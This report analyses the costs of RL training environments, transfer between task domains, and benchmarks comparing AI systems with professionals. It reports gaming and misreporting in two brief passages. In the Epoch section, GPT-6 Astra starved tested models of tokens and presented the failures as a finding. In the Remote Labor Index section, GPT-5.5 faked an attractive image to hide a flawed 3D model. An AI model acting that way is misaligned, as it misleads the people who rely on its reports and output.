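They also argue that it makes little sense to spend $2,400 running a task that cost $100 to write, because a poor task wastes the computing. In August 2025 they predicted that laboratories would be paying a few thousand dollars per task within about a year. They sell expensive tasks, so they had an interest in the prediction, and the usual prices in early 2026 were still lower. But a laboratory might still choose one $1,000 task over ten $100 ones for the reason they give.

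### What laboratories spend

Estimates of total spending differ widely. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Wing VC, in *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, estimated that Anthropic was spending tens of millions of dollars a year with outside vendors on coding and computer use environments, and that this would grow three- to fivefold into 2026. Even the highest spending implied by that estimate is under $500 million. However, the $1 billion plan was still under discussion and may have covered more kinds of environment than coding and computer use.

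Newer figures come from vendors' revenues, which cover more than environments. Mercor sells expert-written tasks and graders, and tests of finished models. Its revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, up 70% from a year earlier, and about 91% of it came from model developers. By June its annualised revenue was $2 billion. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026) relays these numbers from a report by The Information. In *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026), an executive at the data vendor Scale AI put RL at more than half of its training work in February, up from perhaps less than a quarter six months before.

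Chinese laboratories also buy from American vendors. Forbes estimated that the six largest Chinese laboratories spend about $500 million a year with these vendors. According to EconoTimes's *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026), this estimate covers all data work, with no separate figure for environments.

Computing costs much more than environments. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026. At least $5.9 billion of that, a rate of about $12 billion a year, went to training, research and the company's own use of its models. A billion dollars a year on environments would be about a twelfth of that rate.

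### An illustration: training tasks for every occupation

Nobody has published a budget for extending AI to the whole economy, but the prices above allow a rough illustration. Suppose a laboratory needed 500 training tasks for each of the roughly 18,800 entries in O*NET, or 9.4 million tasks in total. Writing them at $1,000 each would cost $9.4 billion, and running them at $2,400 each would cost another $22.6 billion.

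| Training tasks per O*NET entry | Price per task | Total tasks | Cost of tasks | Cost of computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $200 | 1.9 million | $0.4 billion | $4.5 billion |
| 500 | $1,000 | 9.4 million | $9.4 billion | $22.6 billion |
| 1,000 | $2,000 | 18.8 million | $38 billion | $45 billion |

The middle row comes to $32 billion, or nearly three years of Anthropic's spending on training, research and internal computing at its early-2026 rate. One of the largest laboratories could afford that over several years. The cost of the tasks varies a hundredfold between the top and bottom rows, so the illustration supports few conclusions beyond that.

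The number of training tasks per O*NET entry is the weakest assumption. Chi and colleagues used nearly 6,000 tasks for spreadsheets alone, and their model was still mediocre. Kourabi and Patel report that the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks to train one of its models. Spreadsheets and coding each span many O*NET entries, so neither number translates directly into a figure per entry. Completing the training also would not guarantee expert performance on any task.

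The illustration includes entries for physical work and for work without a clear score, although neither fits this method well. A simulated office can't teach a robot to give a massage, and it is hard to write a grader for comforting a patient. The calculation also ignores carry-over between tasks, which could greatly reduce the number needed, since thousands of entries involve similar writing, arithmetic and software. It leaves out the cost of the environments themselves, but copying 5,000 complex products at $300,000 each would add only $1.5 billion.

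Labour could be a tighter limit than money. If an expert needs five hours to write a task, 9.4 million tasks would take 47 million hours, or about 23,500 people working full time for a year. Mercor has more than 5 million experts in its network (Riley, 2026, *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents*), so there may be enough writers, though somebody would still have to check their work.

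### Can AI build the environments?

AI already builds many programming environments. Kourabi and Patel describe a public project that started with 450,000 proposed code changes from the website GitHub. A language model worked out how to install each program, and the programmers' own tests served as graders. The project kept a change only if it made at least one failing test pass and broke nothing else. Fewer than 5% of the changes passed all the filters, which left 21,336 tasks.

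Office work rarely comes with tests, so the generator has to create a problem with a checkable answer. The system in *AutoGym* (Noronha, Ravikumar and Lin, 2026), built at Amazon, first plans which data the solution requires and what a correct answer must contain, then creates the files and the question. In one example, a purchasing manager asks whether his Asia-Pacific suppliers are delivering on time. The system creates a table of 800 deliveries and another of 200 company policies, and adds traps, such as a similar policy with an 85% target for a different measure. It then calculates the answer from the finished tables. Of the 96 relevant deliveries, 78 arrived on time, or 81.25%, which misses the 90% target.

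Generating a task this way costs about $2 to $4, while Noronha and colleagues estimate that a task written by an expert costs $500 to $1,000. However, defects are common in the generated tasks. In one batch of 350 office tasks, 57% at first appeared hard for Claude Opus 4.6, a leading model of early 2026. After repairs and the removal of 70 bad tasks, only 39% were hard, so much of the apparent difficulty came from mistakes in the tasks. People also checked every task that remained. The final share of hard tasks was still higher than the 21.5% in a comparable set written by human experts, but the team had deliberately set the generator to produce difficult tasks.

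Other systems produce candidate tasks even more cheaply. For *Tev* (2026), coding agents wrote each generator once and researchers reviewed it. Each new environment then took about 30 seconds of processor time. *CrossEnv* (2026) combines existing environments into new ones, and 100 of these yielded 51,566 candidate tasks. Building the environments took about 4,000 tokens per candidate, which would cost six cents at $15 per million tokens. This excludes the cost of writing out the tasks and deciding which to accept.

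Checking adds work and is hard to skip. Zhang cites a project that discarded about half of the tasks it had successfully built because a leading model failed all 16 attempts at them. In *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026), checking and repairing a generated web environment took 18 minutes on average. Models trained in the checked environments did better on outside tests than models trained in the unchecked ones.

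A larger number of generated tasks also doesn't mean a proportionally better model. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, varied the number of environments, tasks and attempts per task separately. They measured failure as L = −log(success rate) and fitted:

L = K · D^(−α) + L∞

Here D is the quantity being increased, L∞ is the failure that remains however large D becomes, K is a constant, and α measures how quickly failure falls as D grows. For mathematics and code, α was 0.41 for environments, 0.26 for tasks and 0.11 for attempts. Doubling the number of environments therefore removed about 25% of the avoidable failure, compared with 16% for tasks and 7% for attempts. With only a few environments, adding tasks had almost no effect. In other domains, most of the benefit came from new settings, such as an unfamiliar app, while new content in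 a familiar setting helped very little. A generator that produces many variations on one workplace may therefore help much less than its volume of output suggests.

He and colleagues also found limits on how far generated data can replace real data. Training began to deteriorate when generated tasks outnumbered real ones by about 3.4 to 1, or when generated environments outnumbered real ones by about 9.4 to 1. Their largest model was small by commercial standards, and they caution that the exact ratios depend on the setting.

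At $4 per task, writing the tasks in the middle row of the illustration would cost about $38 million instead of $9.4 billion. If the 3.4 to 1 limit held, about 2.1 million of the tasks would still have to be real, at a cost of $2.1 billion. Computing would cost $22.6 billion in both cases, so even free tasks would reduce the total by less than a third.

Laboratories still pay people to write tasks. Mercor paid about two-thirds of its revenue to human contractors in 2026, which suggests that $4 tasks are not a full substitute. It also spends three times as much on running AI models as on its employees' salaries, according to PYMNTS's *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform* (2026), so it may be automating part of the work. Noronha and colleagues' system still relies partly on AI judges for open-ended tasks, so human experts can add the most where no program can calculate the right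 answer.

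## Does training on some tasks improve performance on others?

The $32 billion illustration priced every O*NET entry as if a model had to learn it from nothing. If training on spreadsheets also makes a model better at invoices, later entries cost less than earlier ones. The last few thousand entries cost almost nothing if training on enough kinds of work makes the model better at nearly everything. Researchers call this effect "transfer", and a forecast of how many tasks AI systems can do depends heavily on how much transfer occurs.

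A simple model shows why. Let c be the cost of training a model on one task from scratch. A share f of that cost is specific to the task, such as practice with one country's tax rules, and no other training reduces it. The rest is shareable, and each task the model has already learned removes a fraction t of whatever shareable cost remains. Then:

cost of the kth task = c · [f + (1 − f)(1 − t)^(k−1)]

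total for N tasks ≈ c · [fN + (1 − f)/t], when N is much larger than 1/t

With no transfer, f is 1 and every task adds as much to the total as the first, so the total is cN. If f is 0, the total levels off at c/t as N grows.

In the middle row of the earlier illustration, each entry needs 500 training tasks at $3,400 each for writing and computing, so c is $1.7 million. The table applies the formula to 18,800 entries, with t set at 0.1%.

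| Specific share of the cost (f) | Total | Cost of the last entry |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (no transfer) | $32 billion | $1.7 million |
| 50% | $17 billion | $850,000 |
| 10% | $4.7 billion | $170,000 |
| 0% | $1.7 billion | About one cent |

On a list this long, the specific share affects the total cost more than the speed of transfer does. Raising t tenfold, to 1%, lowers the total in the 10% row only from $4.7 billion to $3.3 billion. The model also leaves out the fact that training on a new task can make a system worse at old ones, which costs money to repair.

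Nobody has measured f or t for professional work. Researchers have instead trained models in one domain and tested them in others, which is easier.

### From mathematics to other subjects

Mathematics is the usual starting point because answers are easy to check. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) started with Qwen3-14B-Base, an open model that had been through only the first, general phase of training. They trained it on mathematics alone, either by RL, with a reward for each correct final answer, or by supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate worked solutions, here from a stronger model. The table gives some of the scores, in percent.

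| Test | Before | After RL | After imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH500) | 60.4 | 87.8 | 85.0 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| Questions in a conversation (CoQA) | 10.0 | 28.2 | 1.7 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |

Reinforcement learning on mathematics raised the model's scores on all eight tests outside mathematics. Training by imitation improved its mathematics nearly as much but lowered its scores on all four tests that need little reasoning. So the training method can matter as much as the choice of tasks.

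Some of the RL gains probably have little to do with mathematics. The untrained model scored 10% on simple conversational questions, which suggests that it often failed to answer in the expected form, and almost any training would help with that. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) supports this reading. It found that RL on ordinary chat prompts, with answers scored by a reward model (a model that estimates how good an answer is), improved mathematics and programming nearly as much as RL on mathematics did. Training on a second or third domain won't produce the same gain again, so one can't extrapolate from the first transfer result to the thousandth task.

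The same experiments showed much less transfer in the direction that matters for office work, from checkable problems to open-ended answers. Open-ended answers improved substantially only when a reward model scored the responses. When a program checked for correct answers instead, the gains levelled off whichever prompts were used. Practice on checkable problems may therefore do little to improve reports and advice.

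Results are worse for models that could already answer questions properly. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 open models before and after reinforcement learning. On average, the models gained 2.9 percentage points in the domains they had trained on and lost 3.2 elsewhere. The average loss is a rough guide, because changes outside the training domains ranged from −28 to +24 points, and six models improved there.

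Hu and colleagues then ran a controlled experiment, training each copy of one small model on 40,000 problems from a single domain. Training on mathematics improved programming but lowered scores on a group of legal, medical, financial and fact-checking tests. The model's overall score outside mathematics fell by 1.8 points. The same training raised a different small model's score by 1.4 points, so whether the effect is positive or negative depends on the starting model.

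Hu and colleagues' most awkward result for a forecaster is that the copy trained on knowledge questions from many subjects improved at mathematics but got worse at the legal, medical and financial tests, which were supposedly its own domain. They suggest that such subjects share no common method of reasoning. If so, "professional knowledge work" is many families of tasks, and each may need its own training.

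### Which domains share skills?

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, trained models of two sizes on 3,000 examples from each of six domains, one domain at a time. Performance on mathematics, programming and science improved whichever domain the model was trained on. Performance on logic puzzles, questions about tables, and "simulation" (predicting a piece of code's output without running it) improved little unless the model was trained on that same domain.

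They suspect that the first three benefit because the model's earlier training data covered them extensively, so any further training helps the model use what it has already learned. Less familiar skills would have to be trained directly. If this is right, transfer should be good for occupations that people write about at length online and poor for those whose methods companies don't publish.

This pattern is tentative, however. *Transferability for General Reasoning* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used smaller models and six similar domains, and found that training on tables raised simulation scores by 14.6 points, while training on mathematics raised them by only 5.0. Mathematics was also among the domains that helped the others least.

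Both teams found that mixing domains works well. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, a model trained on all six domains usually matched or beat one trained only on the domain being tested. But the mixed model saw the same 3,000 examples from that domain, plus 15,000 from the other five. The result shows that one model can learn six domains without them interfering with each other, which is good news for general-purpose models, but it doesn't show that practice in five domains can reduce the training needed in the sixth. Cheng and colleagues caution that interference could appear as the number of domains grows.

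Interference did appear when they concentrated on difficult problems in one domain. They trained a model on mathematics twice, once on a broad selection of problems and once on mostly difficult ones. The difficult problems raised its score on AIME, a hard mathematics contest, from 15.8% to 21.7%, but lowered its score on HumanEval, a set of easy programming exercises, from 82.3% to 73.1%. A laboratory aiming for expert level at one task may have to include easy tasks from other domains to preserve the model's existing abilities.

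### Agents in unfamiliar surroundings

Most professional work involves many steps in software, so experiments with agents are more relevant than those with exam questions. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) in one of five text environments and tested it in the other four. The environments were an online shop, a search engine, a crafting game, a household and a grid world.

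Averaged over the five environments, training in one raised the score there by 41 points and the scores in the others by 3.4. The second average is small because large gains and losses partly cancel. Practice with the search engine raised the shopping score by 18 points and lowered the household score by 10, while practice in the grid world lowered the shopping score by 18.

Transfer within an environment was excellent. An agent that practised only on the easier shopping tasks improved from 17% to 78% on the harder ones. The specific share in the cost model therefore depends on how one lists the tasks. Most of a hundred tasks in one shop would add almost no cost after the first few, while most of a hundred tasks in unrelated programs, one in each, would add close to the full cost.

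When Xi and colleagues trained a model in one environment after another, it learned the new ones with little loss in the old. Losses were more of a concern in environments a model had never trained in. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports preliminary experiments at Meta in which scores in such environments fell as training continued elsewhere.

Liu and colleagues looked for what limits this loss. Agents kept more of their other skills when they trained in environments that gave them more information and required longer plans. Adding irrelevant details to what the agents saw also helped. Realism did not have this effect. Practice at Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, prepared an agent for a simulated science laboratory better than practice in a simulated household did, although the household tasks look much more like the laboratory ones. How similar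 two occupations look may therefore be a poor predictor of transfer between them.

The most encouraging result comes from Surge AI, which sells RL environments. It built a simulated customer support company with over 2,500 records and 23 software tools. According to *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT* (2026), one pass of training there raised the pass rate of GLM 4.6, a large Chinese model, from 25% to 37% on new tasks in the same company. It also improved the model's results on three outside benchmarks by 4.5% to 7.4%. Those benchmarks also test the use of software tools, and one is set in retail, so the gains were on tasks similar to the training. Still, office jobs have a lot of tool use in common, and a larger model may also transfer better than the small ones in most of these studies. Hu and colleagues did not find that larger models transferred better, but their largest model had only 32 billion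 parameters.

When laboratories buy environments, they seem to assume that training transfers between tasks, but only to a limited extent. One seller told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to make but transfer less well than others, and another interviewee thought demand for them might be shrinking. A researcher wanted tasks that resemble each other and draw on common skills, a request that makes sense only if the buyer expects some transfer. Laboratories wouldn't need so many tasks if they expected a lot of it.

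### Contest programming

Experiments on small models can't show what happens over several generations of the best models. Programming contests give some evidence, because developers have entered both specialised and general systems. One such contest is the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), which gives school students six problems worth 100 points each.

OpenAI entered a specialised system, o1-ioi, in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), by OpenAI's researchers, explains how they made it from o1, a general-purpose model. They first gave o1 more RL on programming, then hand-designed a procedure for the contest. The procedure split each problem into its scored parts, had the model write 10,000 programs for each part, and ran the programs on invented inputs. It then grouped programs that gave identical outputs,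 ranked the groups, and submitted up to 50 programs per problem, the limit for human contestants.

The system scored 213 points, about as many as the median contestant. Submitting 50 programs at random would have scored 156. OpenAI later ran an early version of o3, its next general model, on the same six problems. The researchers had it write about 1,000 programs per problem and submitted the 50 that had taken the most computing to write. It scored 396, well above the gold medal threshold of about 360. During training, o3 had learned on its own to check a fast program by writing a slow one that was certain to be right and comparing their outputs.

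Ratings on the contest website Codeforces separate the steps:

| System | Rating |
|---|---|
| o1 | 1,673 |
| o1 with more RL on programming | 1,807 |
| The same, discarding programs that fail the public tests | 2,092 |
| The same, with the full hand-built procedure | 2,214 |
| o3, with no hand-built procedure | 2,724 |

The hand-built parts added 407 points, three times as many as the extra RL. The next general model then scored another 510 points higher without them, so engineering for one contest helped a lot, but only for a short time.

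The comparison does not show that training on other tasks made o3 good at programming contests. o3 had much more RL than o1-ioi and more recent training data, so it may have improved because it had more and better programming practice. In the cost model, c fell because people no longer had to design a procedure for each task. That lowers the cost of covering more tasks, as transfer would, but a laboratory may still have to supply practice for every new kind of work.

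Researchers also returned to hand-built procedures. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) used one to bring an open general-purpose model to gold-medal level on the 2025 problems. In *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) at NVIDIA report that their system scored 535 points at IOI 2026, against 498 for the best human. They ran it during the contest under the contestants' time and submission limits, but with up to 760 processors.

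Specialised training contributed to this result, but less than one might expect. NVIDIA's general model scored 45.5% on the 2025 problems with one attempt each. Training it to imitate solutions by GLM-5.2, another general-purpose model, raised its score to 59.4%, still below GLM-5.2's own score of 66.0%.

Repeated attempts with feedback added more, taking an earlier version of the specialised model from 304 points to 502 on the 2025 problems. In each of five rounds, the system submitted ten programs per problem, received feedback on which parts they solved, and used it to write better ones. The final adjustments for the 2026 contest made little difference, if any. The live score was 14 points above the average of five later runs with the standard procedure, which ranged from 495 to 546. Testing GLM-5.2 with the same procedure would help show how much the specialised training mattered. If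 GLM-5.2 did as well, the training would have been mainly a way to make NVIDIA's own model competitive.

### Olympiad mathematics

AI progress on the International Mathematical Olympiad followed a similar course. In 2024, two specialised systems from Google DeepMind together scored 28 of 42 points, one point short of a gold medal. AlphaGeometry 2 handled only geometry. AlphaProof wrote proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step, and people had to translate the problems into Lean first. AlphaProof took up to three days to solve a problem, while contestants have four and a half hours for three problems.

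A year later, a version of DeepMind's general-purpose Gemini model and an experimental model from OpenAI each scored 35 points, enough for gold. Both worked in ordinary language and within the contest's time limit. In 2026, AI systems earned perfect scores.

A general-purpose model thus overtook systems built for one subject within a year. However, this model again had not learned mathematics from other work, because DeepMind had given its version of Gemini extra training on mathematical proofs, a collection of good solutions and general advice on Olympiad problems. The problems also change every year, so luck may explain part of the difference between 28 and 35 points. The perfect scores show how far AI has come in this contest, but they don't show whether a laboratory reached them through transfer or through a great deal of practice.

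### Does bought skill show an ability to learn?

François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles to test how well AI handles unfamiliar problems, thinks training on some tasks doesn't improve performance on others. He argued in 2019 that skill at a task comes from built-in knowledge, practice and the ability to learn, and that developers can reach almost any level of skill with enough of the first two. He instead defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills, given what it knew and practised beforehand, a definition Goldfeder and colleagues quote. Suppose one model masters spreadsheets after 6,000 practice problems and another after 60. They get the same score on a spreadsheet test, but the second will need much less training for the next job.

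The best reply to Chollet is that a skill acquired through expensive training is still a skill. It doesn't matter to a biologist that AlphaFold can't learn accounting. Chollet's distinction doesn't affect a count of the tasks AI can do today, but it matters for predicting the next thousand, because a record of expensive successes shows that laboratories could afford those tasks and is only weak evidence of what others would cost.

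Goldfeder and colleagues largely share Chollet's emphasis on learning, but they conclude that AI should specialise. One of their arguments relies on the "no free lunch" theorem, which is roughly that no learning method beats every other across all possible problems. The theorem isn't enough to support that conclusion, because the jobs in O*NET are a tiny and closely related part of all possible problems, and most of them involve language, numbers and other people.

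Goldfeder and colleagues' argument from negative transfer is stronger. Tasks can compete for a model's capacity or pull its training in opposite directions, and the losses on HumanEval and in the online shop are examples. But mixed training on six domains worked about as well as specialising. Goldfeder and colleagues could answer that the largest models often avoid the conflict by sending different inputs to different subsets of their parameters, which the researchers regard as specialisation inside the model. Much of the disagreement is then about what to call specialisation, since a user still sees one system that does many tasks.

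Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, made the best-known argument for general methods in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". He observed that researchers keep building their own knowledge of a subject into AI systems, which helps for a while, but that general methods that use growing computing power, chiefly search and learning, then overtake those systems. His examples include chess and Go. OpenAI's contest systems closely fit this pattern.

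Goldfeder and colleagues accept Sutton's lesson but still expect every task to need its own training. They expect developers to need less and less knowledge of proteins to build a protein-folding system, but they think the system will still benefit from working only on proteins. Sutton's lesson is about what developers should build in by hand, and a general method still needs data and usually a way to score its results. The lesson is also about the long run. NVIDIA's system beat every human at IOI 2026 with a hand-designed procedure around its model, so a forecast for next year that left out such procedures would be too low. Sutton himself doubts that language models follow his lesson, because they learn so much from human text.

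Laboratories pay for models to practise in one program after another, from web browsers to Excel. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who writes about AI, raised the most direct challenge to this approach in late 2025. People don't need to rehearse every program they might use. Patel argues that if models will soon learn on the job as people do, most of this practice is a waste of money, and that if they won't, AI that can do most jobs is not close.

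Training a model inefficiently can still make economic sense, because a company trains it once and can then run as many copies as it likes, whereas every human accountant has to study accounting separately. At $1.7 million per kind of work, such training is a bargain if 100,000 people do that work. Paying for practice can also make sense when a model learns well, just as employers train able recruits, because the practice makes the model useful sooner.

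Patel answers that jobs don't consist of a fixed set of skills that someone could list in advance. An accountant has to know which supplier always sends its invoices late and how the finance director likes the figures laid out, and both may change by next year. Counting such things as tasks would lengthen the list from 18,800 entries to many millions. Each would cost far less than $1.7 million to teach, but a laboratory can't build an environment for a task it doesn't know about. A model would have to learn these tasks in the workplace, from a few examples and usually without a score.

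## On how many kinds of work does AI now match or beat experts?

AI does best today on work that someone can specify fully in advance. The leading models match or beat professionals more than half the time on short office tasks of that kind. They usually fall short on long projects, where the worker has to discover what matters from scattered files. Researchers haven't tested AI on most physical work. Nobody has counted how many kinds of work AI can and can't do at expert level. The best models' scores range from 3% to 100%, mostly because researchers set different tasks and accept different standards of work.

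### Short, well-specified tasks

The broadest comparison with professionals is OpenAI's GDPval. Its 1,320 tasks come from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP (Arora, 2025, *GDPVAL*). An experienced professional first does each task. Others in the same occupation then compare that work with a model's, without knowing which is which, and the score is the share of comparisons that the model wins or ties. GPT-5.2 scored 70.9% in December 2025, and the top model in OpenAI's updated results scored about 74%. Mertens and colleagues found that models' work was at least as good as an average worker's only 49.7% of the time, but they averaged over 41 models.

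GPT-5.2's score of 70.9% is the share of comparisons it won or tied, not the share of occupations in which it beat experts. If every occupation counts equally, it won or tied most of its comparisons in at least 19 of the 44 occupations, and possibly in all of them. Counting ties as successes also raises the score. If a fifth of comparisons end in ties, two equally good workers will each score 60% against the other. But at 70.9%, the professionals could have won more comparisons than GPT-5.2 only if more than 42% were ties, so GPT-5.2 was probably better on average.

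GDPval's 44 occupations include concierges, recreation workers and police supervisors, but its tasks are computer work such as documents and spreadsheets. It therefore leaves out much of the other work in these jobs, such as calming an angry hotel guest. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) objects to choosing fields by their share of GDP, because AI's effects are so unevenly spread.

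Newer scores are less informative about how AI compares with professionals. OpenAI now uses GDPval v2, an internal follow-up with longer assignments, on which GPT-6.2 Astra beat its predecessor by 6.2 percentage points, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis runs its own version of the original test, but it compares models with each other and not with professionals. A newer model can be worse at office work. Artificial Analysis (2026) rated GPT-6 Astra about 45 points below the older GPT-5.6 Sol on the Elo scale used in chess, which means Astra would win about 44% of comparisons between the two. Astra also took about half as many steps per task, so it may have scored lower simply because it did less work.

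Mercor, which sells expert-written tasks, ran a much smaller test that scored people and models by the same rules. *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) reports that 12 licensed accountants, with an average of about five and a half years' experience, worked through four month-end closes. In this kind of task, an accountant searches a company's files for the right numbers, does the calculations and delivers a table of results.

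The accountants scored about 37% on average, and their scores ranged from 0% to about 90%. Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 attempts. It finished each in under ten minutes, while most human attempts took between half an hour and three hours. For each criterion met, the model cost $0.21 and the accountants cost $10.35. As recently as early 2025, the best models still scored below the human average.

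The 37% doesn't mean that accountants get most of their ordinary work wrong. Mercor had simplified these tasks from a benchmark written to defeat AI, so they contained many traps, and missing one number could make several later figures wrong. The people who wrote the tasks expected a junior accountant to score only 30% and a mid-level one 55%. The participants also had no colleagues to ask and didn't already know the company. Still, the model made no mistakes on realistic accounting problems where every professional in the study made some. By this report's definition, that is expert level at one kind of task, though 12 people and four scenarios are too few to show how much other accounting work the model can do at that level.

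### Long projects and scattered information

Performance drops sharply when the instructions neither contain nor point to all the relevant information. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026) introduced 91 tasks set in four simulated several-week projects in fields such as data science and corporate strategy. For one task, a model may have to search hundreds of files, including emails, chat messages and meeting transcripts that contradict each other. It then has to produce something a company could use, such as a financial model or a board presentation.

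In June 2026 the best model, Claude Fable 5, met every criterion on about three of the 91 tasks (3%). On 31 tasks, no model met more than half of the criteria. Scores were low partly because the information needed was scattered across files. The stronger models met about 55% of the criteria that required only the instructions, and about 40% of those that required five or more files. They therefore missed about 45% of criteria even when the instructions contained everything they needed.

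The 3% is probably out of date. Claude Sonnet 5.5 now leads the leaderboard for Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1* with a rating of 1,811, against 1,669 for Claude Fable 5.1, a successor to June's best model. However, these ratings combine the criteria with comparisons between models, and can't be converted into a share of tasks finished. AA-Briefcase also has no human score. This matters because, as Mercor's accountants show, a professional who spent a day on one of these tasks might not meet every criterion either.

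Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks that its own staff do regularly, ranging from graphic design to research on data centres. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, each model received about the same background information as a new employee, a workspace and a Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. Models in the study did better at coding and data analysis than at work that called for judgement. But Hong, Burnham and Bye would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision. In a pilot experiment, for example, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing so few tokens that 22% of runs produced no answer, then presented these failures as a finding about the models'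 abilities.

Epoch's test is a little harsher than it looks. The team removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably in one try. Keeping it would have made the result one out of 12 instead of none out of 11. Employees' first drafts also often need revision. But in November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two newer models and four others, and none met the standard for employees.

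The Remote Labor Index compares AI systems with paid professionals on 240 freelance projects, worth an average of about $600 each, in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. Human evaluators at the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, compare each AI result with the professional's. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that Fable 5's work was at least as good on 16.1% of projects, up from 2.5% for the best system eight months earlier. The evaluators could test Fable 5 on only 218 projects, but its score would still be 14.6% if it had failed the other 22.

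GDPval and the Remote Labor Index set nearly the same bar for success, yet GPT-5.2 scored 70.9% on the first and the newer GPT-5.5 only 6.3% on the second. Most of the gap must therefore come from the kind of work. Many of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index require graphical software, such as 3D design programs, which AI agents still use badly. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a building while its 3D model remained flawed.

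That trick also shows why automatic grading can mislead. An evaluator has to open the 3D model to notice the problem, and AI judges are bad at this for the same reason AI workers are. The judges ranked the AI models in the right order but put GPT-5.5's score almost three times too high. A forecaster can therefore trust an AI judge's ranking more than its estimate of how much work AI can do.

### Criteria met or whole tasks finished?

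The scores so far measure different things:

| Test | Bar for success | Human comparison | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | As good as a professional's work | Each task | About 74% of comparisons |
| Accountant study | Score on fixed criteria | 12 accountants, about 37% | 100% |
| Remote Labor Index | As good as a professional's work | Each project | 16% of projects |
| AA-Briefcase, June 2026 | Every criterion met | None | 3% of tasks |
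| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Acceptable from an employee | The employer's usual standard | 65% of criteria, but no acceptable task |

Epoch's result has two numbers because a model can meet most of the criteria without finishing a single task. Suppose each task has 20 criteria, and a model has a 95% chance of meeting each one, independently of the others. It meets 95% of all criteria, but the chance that it meets all 20 on a given task is:

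0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

The same model meets nearly all the criteria but fails to complete almost two-thirds of the tasks. The table shows how the two measures change together.

| Criteria met | Tasks with all 20 criteria met |
|---|---|
| 65% | 0.02% |
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

Progress also looks very different on the two counts. A model that improves from meeting 65% of criteria to meeting 90% has closed most of the gap to a perfect score on criteria, but it still completes only 12% of tasks. The last few percentage points on criteria then raise the share of tasks completed to 82%. This jump comes later when tasks are longer. With 50 criteria per task, a model that meets 95% of criteria completes only 8% of tasks.

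Real mistakes aren't independent. The model could meet 95% of the criteria and finish no tasks if it missed exactly one criterion on each, or finish 95% of them if all its misses fell on one task in 20. Mistakes tend to cluster when one wrong figure feeds into others, as in Mercor's accounting problems, so a model may finish more tasks than the table implies. The only safe way to find the share of finished tasks is to count them. On GDP.pdf, a test of reasoning about long professional documents, Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6 Astra met every criterion on 31% of its attempts.

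The more useful count depends on what happens to the work next. A draft that meets 19 of 20 criteria may save an accountant hours if the missing item is easy to spot, but very little time if she has to recheck all 20 to find it. Some criteria also matter more than others, since a client may forgive an untidy heading but not a wrong total. The share of finished tasks is the better guide to whether AI could do the work in place of an expert, as long as a professional could also be expected to finish those tasks.

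### Differences within one occupation

AI can do some tasks in an occupation well and mostly fail at others. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often coding agents complete, without further help, the work that the company's researchers give them. The table combines its figures with two from a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

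| Task | Estimated success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring the training of a model | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching a training run | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code that serves finished models to users | 25% |

AI passes two of these five tasks if passing means succeeding more often than not, and none if it means succeeding nine times in ten. The 29% also suggests that even a leading laboratory's agents can't yet build most training environments alone, which affects how much work it takes to add tasks. Results vary across broader categories too. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) gives 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for research infrastructure.

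The length of a task mattered less than its kind. Agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight, a gap of 11 percentage points, compared with 54 points between the top and bottom of the table. As with Mertens and colleagues' office tasks, length is a poor guide to which tasks AI can complete, though the research group METR uses it to track progress.

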